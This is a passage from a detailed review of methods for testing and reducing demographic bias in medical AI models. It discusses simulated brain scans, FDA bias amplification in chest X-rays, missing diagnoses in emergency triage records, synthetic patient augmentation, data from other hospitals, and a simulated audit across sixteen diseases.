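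Unlearning cannot remove all of that information and still leave a network that predicts the disease well, because the disease itself helps to predict the group. Since 70% of one group and 30% of the other are sick, even a network with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% in both groups would allow an observer to guess the group correctly from its predictions 64% of the time.

This conflict probably explains why unlearning hurt performance on the no-bias data. Nothing in those scans marked the group except the disease, so the only way to make the group harder to predict was to weaken the disease features. Average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.3%. Across the five runs, the standard deviation was 17 points for the TPR and 21 points for the FPR, so some runs flagged far more subjects than others. The average gap stayed small, so someone who checked only the gap would have missed the damage. In a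 hospital, an analyst could easily apply unlearning to an attribute that leaves no mark in the scans or has unreliable labels. Stanley and colleagues note that scanner models and self-reported demographics may be mislabeled.

**Separate group models** began as one model trained for five passes through the full data set. Stanley and colleagues then continued training one copy on each group. The bias effect did not increase the gap compared with group models trained on the no-bias data. The relative gaps were −2.3 points in TPR and −1.5 in FPR for the near version, and similar for the far version.

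But the group models already had a TPR gap of 22.9 points and an FPR gap of 18.7 points when trained on the no-bias data, so the bias effect can't have caused these gaps. Class imbalance caused them. The model trained on a group in which 70% of subjects were sick flagged subjects more readily than the model trained on a group in which 30% were sick. Their TPRs were 93.4% and 70.6%, close to the 93.9% and 73.5% of the single untreated network in the near version. In effect, splitting the data by group gave the models the same information about group membership that the shortcut had supplied.

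Separate models were therefore no improvement for patients. In the near version, the TPR gap was 20.6 points with separate models and 20.4 without any mitigation. In the far version, both gaps were larger than without mitigation. The good result for separate models depends entirely on which baseline one subtracts. Stanley and colleagues point out that, without the no-bias data, a researcher might have blamed the gap on some unknown attribute of the groups.

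The saliency maps would not have revealed the problem either. The region with the bias effect was about as prominent after reweighting and in the separate models as in the no-bias network, and more prominent after unlearning. The separate models made little use of this region and still had a gap of about 20 points, so a saliency map that doesn't highlight the region rules out one cause of a gap but not others.

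### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Stanley and colleagues call the experiment a first feasibility study. It used one network design and one local shape change at a time, and they do not expect the results to apply directly to models trained on real data. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, adds that SimBA can represent biases only as local deformations or artificial changes in intensity, while real scans contain many interacting biases.

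In *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models* (2024), Stanley's team then measured how strongly each layer of the network encoded the disease and the injected biases. They found the biases throughout the network, but a stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that the network used the bias as a shortcut. This is another reason to be careful with unlearning, because it targets encoded biases even though the harm comes from the network using them.

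When the same study put several biases into the scans at once, changes in intensity, such as a scanner might cause, influenced shortcut learning more than changes in shape did. Having several biases also makes reweighting harder. Suppose two unrelated biases each appear in 70% of sick subjects and 30% of healthy ones. Weights based on the first leave the second as predictive as before, so the network could rely on the second instead. An analyst would need to know about both biases and weight their combinations, some of which would be rare.

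No study appears to have repeated the comparison of all three methods on SimBA scans with several biases. The closest evidence comes from real brain scans. *MIMM-X* (2025) tested how well models could distinguish young from old people when age was spuriously associated with both sex and the study that collected the scan. Without mitigation, accuracy was 70.2% on balanced data and 27.2% on data with the associations reversed. Rebalancing the training data raised these figures to 87.3% and 81.9%. The full version of MIMM-X, a method that tries to separate the features for age from those for sex and study, reached 82.6% and 82.8%. A similar but simpler method, based on distance correlation, reached 73.4% and 41.7%. Rebalancing therefore did best on balanced data and about as well as MIMM-X on reversed data, which broadly agrees with the order of reweighting and unlearning in SimBA. However,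 the methods are not identical, and the comparison did not include separate models for each group.

Other methods may do better than the three Stanley and colleagues tried. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the large biased set, with a penalty when its predictions differ from the teacher's, including predictions read from its intermediate layers. On SimBA scans, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, this method outperformed ordinary training and existing methods that use group labels. The student often did about as well as a network trained on data without the bias. The method doesn't need a group label for every image, but someone has to recognize the shortcut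 well enough to assemble the small clean set.

Wrong group labels are easier to reason about, although Stanley and colleagues left testing them for later work. With correct labels, reweighting would lower the share of sick subjects with the bias effect in SimBA from 70% to 50%. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the share would fall only to 58%. With 20% wrong, it would fall only to 64%, leaving about two thirds of the original imbalance. The analyst would not notice, because the weighted data would look balanced by the recorded labels. Only an experiment could show how much of the performance gap would return, because that depends on how the network responds to a weaker shortcut.

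For data without group labels, Engelson, Kahrs and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Reducing Morphological Biases Using Implicit Neural Representations*, look for groups in the deformations that align each brain with a reference. Using these deformations detected biases in brain shape better than using features from general-purpose image models. Rebalancing the training data by the discovered groups, with some generated scans added, then reduced the effect of the bias. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept.

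Two other papers examine errors in the outcome labels. With mammograms, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports that wrong labels in one group changed the network's features mainly for that group. Each group's measured performance also depended on whether the data used to choose the cut-off had correct labels. For segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that standard debiasing methods failed when label errors were concentrated in one group.

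The size of the injected effect remains a weak point in all the SimBA experiments. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used a weak effect and a strong one that was twice as large on average, but both were measured in steps along a principal component, which have no direct clinical meaning. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) extended SimBA so that the experimenter can set the volume of a chosen brain region, with an average error between 0.3% and 2.66%. One variable can also change two regions together, as age might. An experimenter could now inject a bias that matches a volume difference measured between real groups of patients.

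## Adding a known bias to real scans and records

In synthetic brains, the only differences between groups are the ones someone programmed. Hospital data contain real anatomy and record-keeping, but nobody knows every way the groups differ. As a compromise, researchers can change one thing in the real data, such as who enters the training set or which diagnoses the model receives, and compare the model's errors with and without the change.

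### Amplifying a bias in chest X-rays

*Bias amplification to facilitate the systematic evaluation of bias mitigation methods* (2024), by Burgon, Zhang and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two ways to enlarge a subgroup performance gap. The researchers released the code as a tool called *bias.myti.report*. They tested both methods on a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the National Institutes of Health funds. They compared women with men, and Black patients with White patients.

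"Bias amplification" usually refers to a fault in which a model predicts a larger difference between groups than the data contain, as in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. In the FDA work, it means that the experimenter enlarges the bias on purpose.

The first approach, quantitative misrepresentation, changes no image. It selects training patients so that the disease is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose that 90% of the women in the training set have COVID-19 and 10% of the men. If the network can recognize sex from the image, sex becomes a strong clue to the diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction on such data is

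odds of disease = odds in the patient's group in the training set × evidence from the image

where the evidence is how many times more likely the image is in a sick patient than in a well one. The odds start at 9 to 1 for a woman and 1 to 9 for a man, so the same ambiguous image gives a positive result for her and a negative one for him.

The blood marker from the earlier worked example shows how the strength of the bias depends on the selection. The marker follows N(2,1) in sick patients and N(0,1) in well patients of both sexes, and the model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. A model that learned the training data perfectly would have these error rates:

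| Share sick in training, women / men | TPR, women | TPR, men | FPR, women | FPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 60% / 40% | 88.5% | 78.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| 70% / 30% | 92.3% | 71.8% | 28.2% | 7.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 98.2% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 1.8% |

The equalized-odds gap grows from zero to 52 points. The AUC stays at 0.92 for both sexes in every row, because each group's scores only shift.

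Burgon and colleagues saw this pattern in real X-rays. When they amplified the sex-related bias, the share of COVID-19 cases the model detected (the TPR) rose from 65% to 90% for women and fell from 66% to 18% for men, while the difference in AUC between the sexes stayed about the same.

The four rates in the 70/30 row are within two points of those that Stanley and colleagues measured in the near version of the synthetic brain scans, which had the same split between groups. Their network apparently relied on the shortcut about as much as was useful on the training data.

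Networks may differ in how much they use an added bias. *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, a controlled study with synthetic biases, found that how much a model exaggerates a bias correlates with its accuracy, its capacity and the amount of training data, and can vary greatly during training. Two models trained on the same split may therefore have different performance gaps before any mitigation, so researchers should report the measured gap as well as the split.

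Selecting patients to add a bias also shrinks the training set. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group is sick. A training set in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men are sick can include all 500 sick women but only about 56 healthy ones, and all 500 healthy men but only about 56 sick ones. That leaves about 1,110 of the 2,000 patients. Unless the researcher trains on sets of the same size at every bias strength, some of the lost performance will come from having fewer patients.

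In the second approach, inductive transfer learning, researchers first train the network to classify a patient attribute, such as sex or race, and then train it further on the clinical task. The network starts the clinical task with features that already distinguish the groups, which makes it more likely to use those features for the diagnosis. Researchers still need to check whether it does, because Stanley's team found that a network can encode a bias strongly without relying on it as a shortcut.

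### Testing repairs at different strengths

Amplifying a bias lets a researcher test the same mitigation method on models with small and large gaps. One example in the FDA tool compares methods after the researchers amplified a sex-related bias, and shows each group's predicted prevalence, the share of patients the model flags. The difference in predicted prevalence between the groups is the demographic parity gap. This gap can close without any benefit to patients, so a comparison of methods should also report the TPR and FPR.

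The best method may well depend on the strength of the bias. Reweighting a 70/30 split, as in SimBA, takes weights of 0.71 and 1.67. A 90/10 split takes weights of 0.56 and 5, so a few dozen healthy women count for as much as all 500 sick ones. By a standard formula, an average from the weighted 70/30 data is as precise as one from 84% as many equally weighted patients, compared with 36% for the 90/10 data. Reweighting could therefore work well against a mild bias but become erratic against a severe one.

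Group-specific thresholds avoid that problem in the worked example. As with the faulty device, they cancel the shift completely, whatever its size. The hospital would need some data without the false association to set the thresholds, and would have to use the patient's sex whenever the model gave a result.

Quantitative misrepresentation favors some mitigation methods because it creates only one kind of cause for performance gaps, a difference in prevalence between groups. *No Fair Lunch* says that subgroup-aware resampling may be sound in theory for such differences, and that adversarial training has shown promise on benchmark data sets. But groups can also differ in how their disease looks on a scan or in how experts label it, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* warns that each mechanism may need its own mitigation strategy.

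The FDA lists the tool in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* as a way to evaluate mitigation methods on models with varying amounts of bias. It cautions companies there that it has not evaluated whether any listed tool suits a specific use. No later FDA study appears to have used the tool. In September 2025 the FDA published a related tool from the same group, DRAGen, which generates virtual samples from real images to estimate what kind of error a model tends to make on patients unlike those in its data. DRAGen doesn't add a bias, and the number of real samples it needs from each subgroup is unknown.

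### Missing diagnoses in emergency triage

With health records, a researcher can give the model two versions of the same patient's record. Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* with a version of TriageGO, software that helps emergency departments decide who needs care first. The software predicts the risk of hospital admission, an emergency procedure, and a critical outcome (death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care), then converts the three risks into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

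The inputs include age, vital signs, the patient's main complaint and the problem list, a section of the record where clinicians enter diagnoses. Race is not an input. The model receives a zero for an unrecorded diagnosis, just as it does for a condition the patient doesn't have. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review of 107 other risk prediction tools based on health records, of which 49 did not account for missing data.

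Teeple and colleagues used 61,782 visits to the Johns Hopkins Hospital emergency department in 2016 and 2017. About two thirds of the 37,196 patients were Black and the rest were non-Hispanic White. The researchers trained the model on part of the data and made two copies of each test visit. One copy had the problem list as it stood at triage, and the other had the list from the end of the visit, after clinicians had added diagnoses. The experiment partly corrects a real flaw in the records and measures how the errors change, rather than injecting a bias.

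These are the results for predicted admission, with the cut-off set at a risk of 20%:

| | Black patients, triage list | Black patients, final list | White patients, triage list | White patients, final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 58.3% | 72.7% | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| FPR | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| Average calibration error | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 7.1 points | 3.7 points |

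Fuller lists helped the model find patients who needed admission. For every 1,000 such patients, it flagged about 143 more Black patients and 159 more White patients. False alarms also became more common. Nine of the ten most important diagnoses go with a higher risk, so adding diagnoses raised scores for sick and well patients alike.

The gain in AUC was almost identical for the two groups. The FPR rose 2.4 points more for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.1). The TPR also rose slightly more for them, but that difference could have been due to chance. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing diagnoses are unlikely to cause large differences in this model's performance between Black and White patients.

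Whether the fuller lists made the model more equal depends on the measure. Calculated from the published rates, the equalized-odds gap for admission widened from 6.6 to 9.0 points, while the difference in calibration error narrowed from 5.2 to 2.8 points. The wider gap is not clearly bad for White patients, since a false alarm at triage can mean being seen sooner.

A larger problem is that the final list is also incomplete, perhaps more so for Black patients. At triage, the list was empty in about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end, it was still empty in 24% of visits by Black patients and 20% of visits by White patients. Teeple and colleagues offer several possible reasons. White patients may have had more missing diagnoses to begin with, for instance if they more often came from outside the area for specialist care. Black patients were younger (mean age 43, compared with 48) and may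 have had fewer conditions to record. But Black patients were also more likely to leave without being seen (15.1% compared with 12.6%) and to go home from the emergency department (61.9% compared with 51.6%), which gave clinicians less chance to update their lists. The experiment can't restore diagnoses that clinicians never made, so it may underestimate the harm to the group with less complete care.

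The final list can also contain information that was not available at triage, such as sepsis or kidney injury that developed after the patient arrived. Teeple and colleagues repeated the analysis without updating those two diagnoses, and the results did not change. They add that most cases of both conditions begin before a patient reaches hospital. They also tried other cut-offs, and the differences stayed similar in size and direction.

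These checks do not fully address the possibility that admission itself lengthens the list of diagnoses. An admitted patient spends days with clinicians who take histories and order tests, so a newly recorded diagnosis may partly reveal that the patient was admitted, which is the outcome the model is predicting. Some of the gain in AUC probably comes from this, in which case better records at triage would help less than the table suggests. The comparison between groups is less vulnerable to this problem than the overall gain, but it could still be affected because White patients went home less often. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to TriageGO or to the company that licenses it.

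In her dissertation, *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, Teeple (2023) puts more weight on the difference between groups, and reads the greater improvement for White patients as a sign that racism shapes which data go missing. She also tested ways of handling missing laboratory results in a model that predicts death to help allocate palliative care. None removed the existing disparities. Adding an input that marks a result as missing produced the largest disparities and would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

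Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining for Equitable Health*, took the opposite approach and deleted information from intensive care records, using a map of how medical events relate to one another to make the deletions realistic. Getzen and her colleague Qi Long told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that models trained on incomplete records performed poorly for patients with less access to care. This result need not conflict with the small differences at Johns Hopkins, because the two experiments tested different things. Getzen and colleagues chose how much to delete and for whom, so they could study severe loss of data, whereas Teeple and colleagues measured the effect of the diagnoses that one hospital happened to add during a visit.

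A researcher who deletes data from real records can compare the result with the originals, but the originals may already be incomplete. If patients with less access to care have sparse records to begin with, the deletions add to losses that the researcher can't see.

### Biases that were there already

The main weakness of partly simulated data is that the real data can contain other biases. The women and men in a collection of X-rays may differ in age or in the machines that scanned them, and a model can learn those differences along with the injected one. A real collection has no bias-free version like SimBA's, so even the baseline model, trained without amplifying the bias, has an unknown mixture of biases.

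Burgon and colleagues can vary the strength of the amplification without changing the patient population, so a gap that grows as the amplification gets stronger is good evidence of the injected bias. The difference in AUC stayed steady, which also suggests that the amplification strengthened the association between group and diagnosis, while the model still separated sick from well patients within each group about as well as before.

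This reasoning works best if the biases add up, and even then they can cancel out. Suppose an existing bias lowers the TPR for women by 10 points relative to men. A mild amplification in women's favor would bring the gap to zero, and a mitigation method tested at that strength would seem to have no gap to correct. Testing amplification in each direction would reveal the existing bias, because the gap would be larger in one direction than in the other. In the COVID-19 experiment, the TPRs before amplification were 65% and 66%, so there was little existing TPR gap, although two unknown biases could have been offsetting each other.

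Trying to reduce one bias can also worsen another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* tested reweighting on real patient records. Weighting by neighborhood deprivation reduced the bias by deprivation but increased the bias by race. Weighting by language created a language bias where there had been almost none. For patients who did not speak English, the ratio of true positive rates rose from 0.91 to 1.35 and the ratio of false positive rates fell from 0.84 to 0.29, where 1 means equal rates. A researcher who amplified a language bias and measured only the language gap would miss any such effect on race.

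An amplified association also differs from many natural ones because the experimenter knows it is false. Making the model ignore the group can then only help, apart from any damage to other features. In a hospital, group membership may carry real information about disease. *No Fair Lunch* gives the example of age, which is clinically useful, so adversarial training that forced a model to ignore it would make its predictions worse. An amplification experiment can't show whether a model should ignore a real difference in prevalence.

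Natural gaps can also involve more than a shift in scores. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* examined an unamplified sex gap in pneumonia detection that included a difference in AUC. Adversarial training alone reduced that difference to 0.003, while sampling women and men equally left it at 0.027. In SimBA, where the bias was injected, reweighting did better than the adversarial method, so the ranking there did not predict the ranking here. The two comparisons are not equivalent, though, because sampling the sexes equally balances the number of women and men the model sees but need not remove an association between sex and pneumonia. Combining the two methods reduced the excess of false alarms among women, but it raised the TPR more for men than for women, which widened the TPR gap.

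## Adding simulated patients from under-represented groups

Sampling women and men equally is possible only if the data contain enough of each. When a group is small, the obvious remedy is to recruit more of its members, but that is expensive, and impossible if the data are historical. Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024), in *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias*, tested a substitute, which is to simulate the missing patients and add them to the training data. (Generated patients can also enlarge a test set, which raises different problems.)

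### How synthetic minority augmentation works

Suppose a data set records sex, age, blood pressure and heart disease, and has too few women. Synthetic minority augmentation then takes three steps:

1. A generator learns the variables in sequence. One model predicts age from sex, a second predicts blood pressure from sex and age, and a third predicts heart disease from the other three. Each model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
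2. The generator creates an artificial copy of the whole data set. For each patient it draws a sex, then an age from the range that the first model predicts for that sex, and so on. The analyst keeps only as many artificial women as it takes to restore their proper share.
3. The analyst adds these women to the real patients.

The analyst then fits a logistic regression to the combined data. Because each artificial copy is random, Juwara and colleagues made 100 copies, analyzed each separately and averaged the results.

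The trees learn from both the men and the women in the data set. If there are too few women for the trees to find a separate pattern, the generated women will tend to follow the men's pattern. This helps if the pattern is the same for both sexes, but otherwise it makes the generated data misleading.

### Deleting patients to see what comes back

In the simulation, Juwara and colleagues drew 5,000 patients in two groups of about equal size and used 70% of them for training. They then deleted between 15% and 95% of one group from the training data. They chose these patients either at random or only from those who lacked a certain feature. That feature was either almost unrelated to group or more strongly related to it. They repeated this 500 times and compared each result with the model trained before the deletions.

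The rival methods included undersampling, which discards patients from the larger group, and oversampling, which repeats patients from the smaller one. SMOTE creates new patients by interpolating between similar real ones. Propensity-score adjustment adjusts the regression for each patient's estimated probability of belonging to the group. The last method was a random forest that draws equal numbers of patients from both groups.

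In the random-deletion experiments, the complete data gave an average AUC of 0.72 and an average odds ratio of 1.25. The odds ratio measures how strongly group membership is associated with the outcome.

| | AUC, 50% deleted | Odds ratio, 50% deleted | AUC, 80% deleted | Odds ratio, 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.71 | 1.49 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Undersampling | 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
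| Oversampling | 0.71 | 1.45 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| SMOTE | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | – | 0.66 | – |
| Synthetic augmentation | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

When half the group was deleted, synthetic augmentation recovered the odds ratio almost exactly. The AUC had barely fallen, so there was little of it to recover. When 80% was deleted, augmentation improved the AUC by only 0.01 over no repair and left the odds ratio slightly further from the truth. The odds ratio also varied twice as much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.25). Augmentation did better when the deleted patients lacked the feature more strongly related to group. With 80% deleted, it gave an odds ratio of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for no repair. Juwara and colleagues conclude that their method did best up to 50% deletion and that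 no method was consistently best from 80% upward.

The average odds ratio of 1.49 over 500 runs is also puzzling. If a logistic regression has the right formula, deleting patients according to features it already includes should make its estimates noisier but leave their average about right. Part of what the method corrected may therefore be an artifact of the simulation.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risks and actual outcomes, hardly changed even after severe deletions. Synthetic augmentation matched or beat the other methods on the smaller group's Brier score. The fairness measures were the demographic parity gap, the difference in true-positive rates, and an average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. All three moved further from their original values as more patients were deleted, and synthetic augmentation generally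 brought them closest to those values.

### Four real data sets

Juwara and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Canadian health survey (63,522 people), a Danish colon cancer registry (12,855), a colon cancer trial (1,543) and a breast cancer data set (277). They treated each data set as complete, then deleted 15% to 80% of one group.

In the Canadian survey, the model of cardiovascular health had an AUC of 0.70 and an odds ratio for sex of 1.58. Randomly deleting 80% of the women changed these only to 0.69 and 1.66. Synthetic augmentation then gave 0.70 and 1.56, and oversampling gave 0.70 and 1.65, so here augmentation still came closer to the original odds ratio, even at 80% deletion. Augmentation worked least well on the breast cancer data.

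The number of patients left probably matters more than the percentage deleted. Deleting 80% leaves roughly 4,000 women in the survey's training data, 350 members of the smaller group in the simulation, and 18 in the breast cancer data. A hospital judging whether the method might work should therefore count its patients from the under-represented group, not just calculate how under-represented they are.

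Restoring the original result also does not necessarily close the gap between groups. The survey model had a TPR difference of 9.2 points between women and men before any deletion, and a method that perfectly recovered the missing women would bring that difference back.

### Why generated patients add no information

Suppose a data set has 20 patients from a group, of whom 3 had a heart attack. The estimated rate is 15%, with a standard error of 8 points. A generator that reproduces these data perfectly can make another 1,000 patients, about 150 of them with heart attacks. Treating all 1,020 as real patients would give a standard error of 1.1 points. But if the true rate is 25%, the generated patients repeat the error in the original 20. Averaging over 100 artificial copies reduces the noise from the generator, but it can't correct for which 20 patients happened to be in the data.

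Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) formalize this in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding generated patients is equivalent to giving the real ones more weight. With limited data, they measure a method's error by how far its TPR gap is from that of an ideal model trained on balanced groups. They prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of real patients. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many real patients, however many the generator produces.

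Giving the smaller group extra weight can still help when the same features predict the outcome differently in two groups, because it shifts a shared model toward the smaller group. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, simulated groups with and without such a difference. When the two groups had the same coefficients, every kind of augmentation only added noise. When the coefficients differed, SMOTE raised the smaller group's AUC, but so did simple weighting and oversampling, which create no new patients. CTGAN, a neural network that generates patient records, had much less effect.

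Adding generated patients can also reduce the gap somewhat more than reweighting, because the generator adds an assumption. SMOTE, for example, assumes that a patient halfway between two similar sick patients would also be sick. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, the TPR gap was 28.0 points without mitigation, 23.6 after reweighting and 21.4 after SMOTE made all combinations of group and outcome equally common. Choosing how many patients to add to each combination, instead of making the combinations equal in size, reduced the gap to 14.5 points. The results became unstable when the group was very small. Balancing the numbers does not necessarily close the gap, because sick patients in the two groups can still have different features.

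A generator trained beforehand on other data is an exception because it can bring in outside information, though that information may not fit the group. Generated images have had mixed results. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that training with generated chest X-rays reduced gaps in underdiagnosis on every data set, but on one of them, the AUC difference between the best- and worst-served groups by sex and race stayed at 0.149.

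The evidence from patient records is weaker. Kumar and Rose trained models to predict death in hospital among heart failure patients, using either 43,663 hospitalizations from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, or 23,566 from Stanford. They tested the models on later Stanford patients. No augmentation method consistently raised the AUC within groups. CTGAN raised the TPR for some groups by 4 to 13 points at a risk cut-off of 50%, but it did not improve the poor TPR when they chose the cut-off for accuracy.

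The Boston data contain 29,614 hospitalizations of White patients and 45 of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, so making the groups equal in size would require more than 650 generated hospitalizations for each real one in the smaller group. About six of the 45 ended in death, or 13%, compared with 4% of the group's 1,053 hospitalizations in the later Stanford data. The hospitals' death rates may differ, but six deaths are too few to tell, and a generator would reproduce the 13% rate across thousands of generated hospitalizations.

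Generators can also misrepresent the groups they are meant to add. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CTGAN on intensive care records and found 21 combinations of age, race and sex whose share of the generated patients was less than 80% of their share of the real patients. Adding generated patients to the records before training reduced this number to 16. They did not test whether a clinical model trained on the resulting data works better. In *SynthCraft*, adding generated patients by ethnicity to an American health survey lowered the AUC with every generator, but the original model already performed well and consistently across groups.

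### Adding real patients from other hospitals

Real patients from another hospital add information, but they also bring that hospital's case mix and record-keeping. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this trade-off on intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from each hospital and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or 1,000 more from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. In a separate experiment, they added only patients from the group they wanted to help.

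Adding more data did not reliably improve accuracy. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy sometimes fell for Black patients even when the added data came from the same hospital.

Tan and colleagues also tried three rules for choosing a source: the highest share of patients from the group, the largest number of them, or the closest resemblance between its patients and those at the target hospital. None of these predicted the change in accuracy with logistic regression. All three did with one type of neural network, but only for Black patients. A further check of the first rule on MIMIC-IV adds little evidence, because the published table pairs each group's change in share with a different group's change in accuracy.

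The mean discrepancy was a better guide. This is the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. It can't be larger than the model's error rate, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Tan and colleagues propose adding the source that most reduces this discrepancy between predicted and actual death rates. However, part of the correlation they found follows automatically from this minimum error rate, and a model with no discrepancy can still flag the wrong patients. Their rule also requires training a model with each possible source and testing it on labeled patients from the group, and researchers can use the same test results to compare the TPR and FPR directly.

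They then combined added data with calibration, a correction to the predicted risks after training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of source:

| | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients, added data | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black patients, with calibration | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other patients, added data | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
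| Other patients, with calibration | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White patients, added data | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White patients, with calibration | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best, but their figures clearly support this only for White patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst case worse, perhaps because the team fitted the correction on only 200 patients, most of whom would usually have been White.

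Some of the spread between the best and worst sources must also be due to chance. At one hospital, 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and each of them would change the group's accuracy by 14 points.

### Estimating what data a group needs

Before collecting more data, it helps to know whether a lack of data is the problem. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this, called AEquity, in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on increasing numbers of patients from a group. They then plot its error against the number of patients and estimate a sample size from the curvature of this learning curve. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means twice as many patients.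 A higher value suggests that the group is harder to learn.

They also calculate the value for both groups combined. They recommend collecting mainly from the group with the higher value if combining the groups makes learning harder, and equal numbers from each if it doesn't.

For chest X-rays, they used a sample of 1,024 to choose the mix of Black and White patients in a training set of 30,000. They drew these patients from existing data rather than recruiting them. With a standard image network, the difference in AUC between Black and White patients shrank for all nine findings, by between 29% and 96.5%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model improved for both groups, with AUC rising from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, the gap narrowed even though the model got worse for both groups, with AUC falling from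 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients.

Most of the benefit disappeared with a larger, more accurate network. The AUC for pneumonia in Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784, but the AUC for pneumothorax (air around the lung) fell slightly in both groups. AEquity recommended keeping the original mix for four of the nine findings.

The measure may be more useful for finding problems that adding patients would not solve. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to 1,024 patients from the cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not detectably when the label was the number of chronic conditions. This suggests that the label was the problem, and adding patients with the same cost label would not have fixed it.

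A third test, on predicting death from survey data, is less convincing. The value was 7.0 for White patients, 6.6 for Black patients and 7.0 for both combined. Under the published rule, any priority should have gone to White patients, but Gulamali and colleagues prioritized Black patients. They also changed the outcome from death within one year to death within five years. The AUC gap fell by up to 80%, but that drop can't be attributed entirely to the added patients, because the two models predicted different outcomes.

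## An audit tested on sixteen simulated diseases

The experiments described so far tested models, training data or mitigation methods, and mostly relied on the assumption that an audit could measure the gap between groups. Roy and colleagues instead tested an audit procedure called KAISEN, which sorts patients into groups, measures the gaps between them, looks for a cause, adjusts the model's output and then monitors the model over time. They ran it on simulated patients with 16 diseases to find the conditions under which each step fails.

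### The simulated patients

The generator creates 12,000 patients for each disease. A single socioeconomic factor, whose average depends on race, underlies each patient's income, education, insurance and neighborhood deprivation. Insurance also depends on age. Including others such as sex, housing and disability, each patient has 15 attributes. The model receives none of them and uses only clinical columns, some of which are proxy features.

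A logistic model determines who is sick:

log-odds of disease = base level + clinical features × coefficients + 0.6 × social gradient + noise

The base level varies by disease, so between 17% and 38% of patients are sick. The social gradient is a real difference in risk that makes each disease 1.5 to 2.5 times as common in the most disadvantaged group as in the least disadvantaged one.

Roy and colleagues generated each disease under three settings:

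- **No injected bias.** About 4% of recorded outcomes are wrong in every group.
- **Inflated proxies.** The generator raises the disadvantaged group's values in the proxy columns but leaves true risk unchanged.
- **Wrong labels.** The generator flips about 40% of the recorded outcomes of uninsured patients.

The third setting is extreme, since flipping 50% would make the records no better than coin tosses. If 30% of uninsured patients are sick, the records will list 46% as sick, and most of those will be healthy.

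A gap can appear even in the first setting, because a model that predicts risk correctly flags more people in a group with more disease. To look for the cause of a gap, Roy and colleagues therefore compared each biased data set with an unbiased one that had the same disease and random seed (the number that starts the random generator). Sixteen diseases with three seeds each gave 48 runs per setting.

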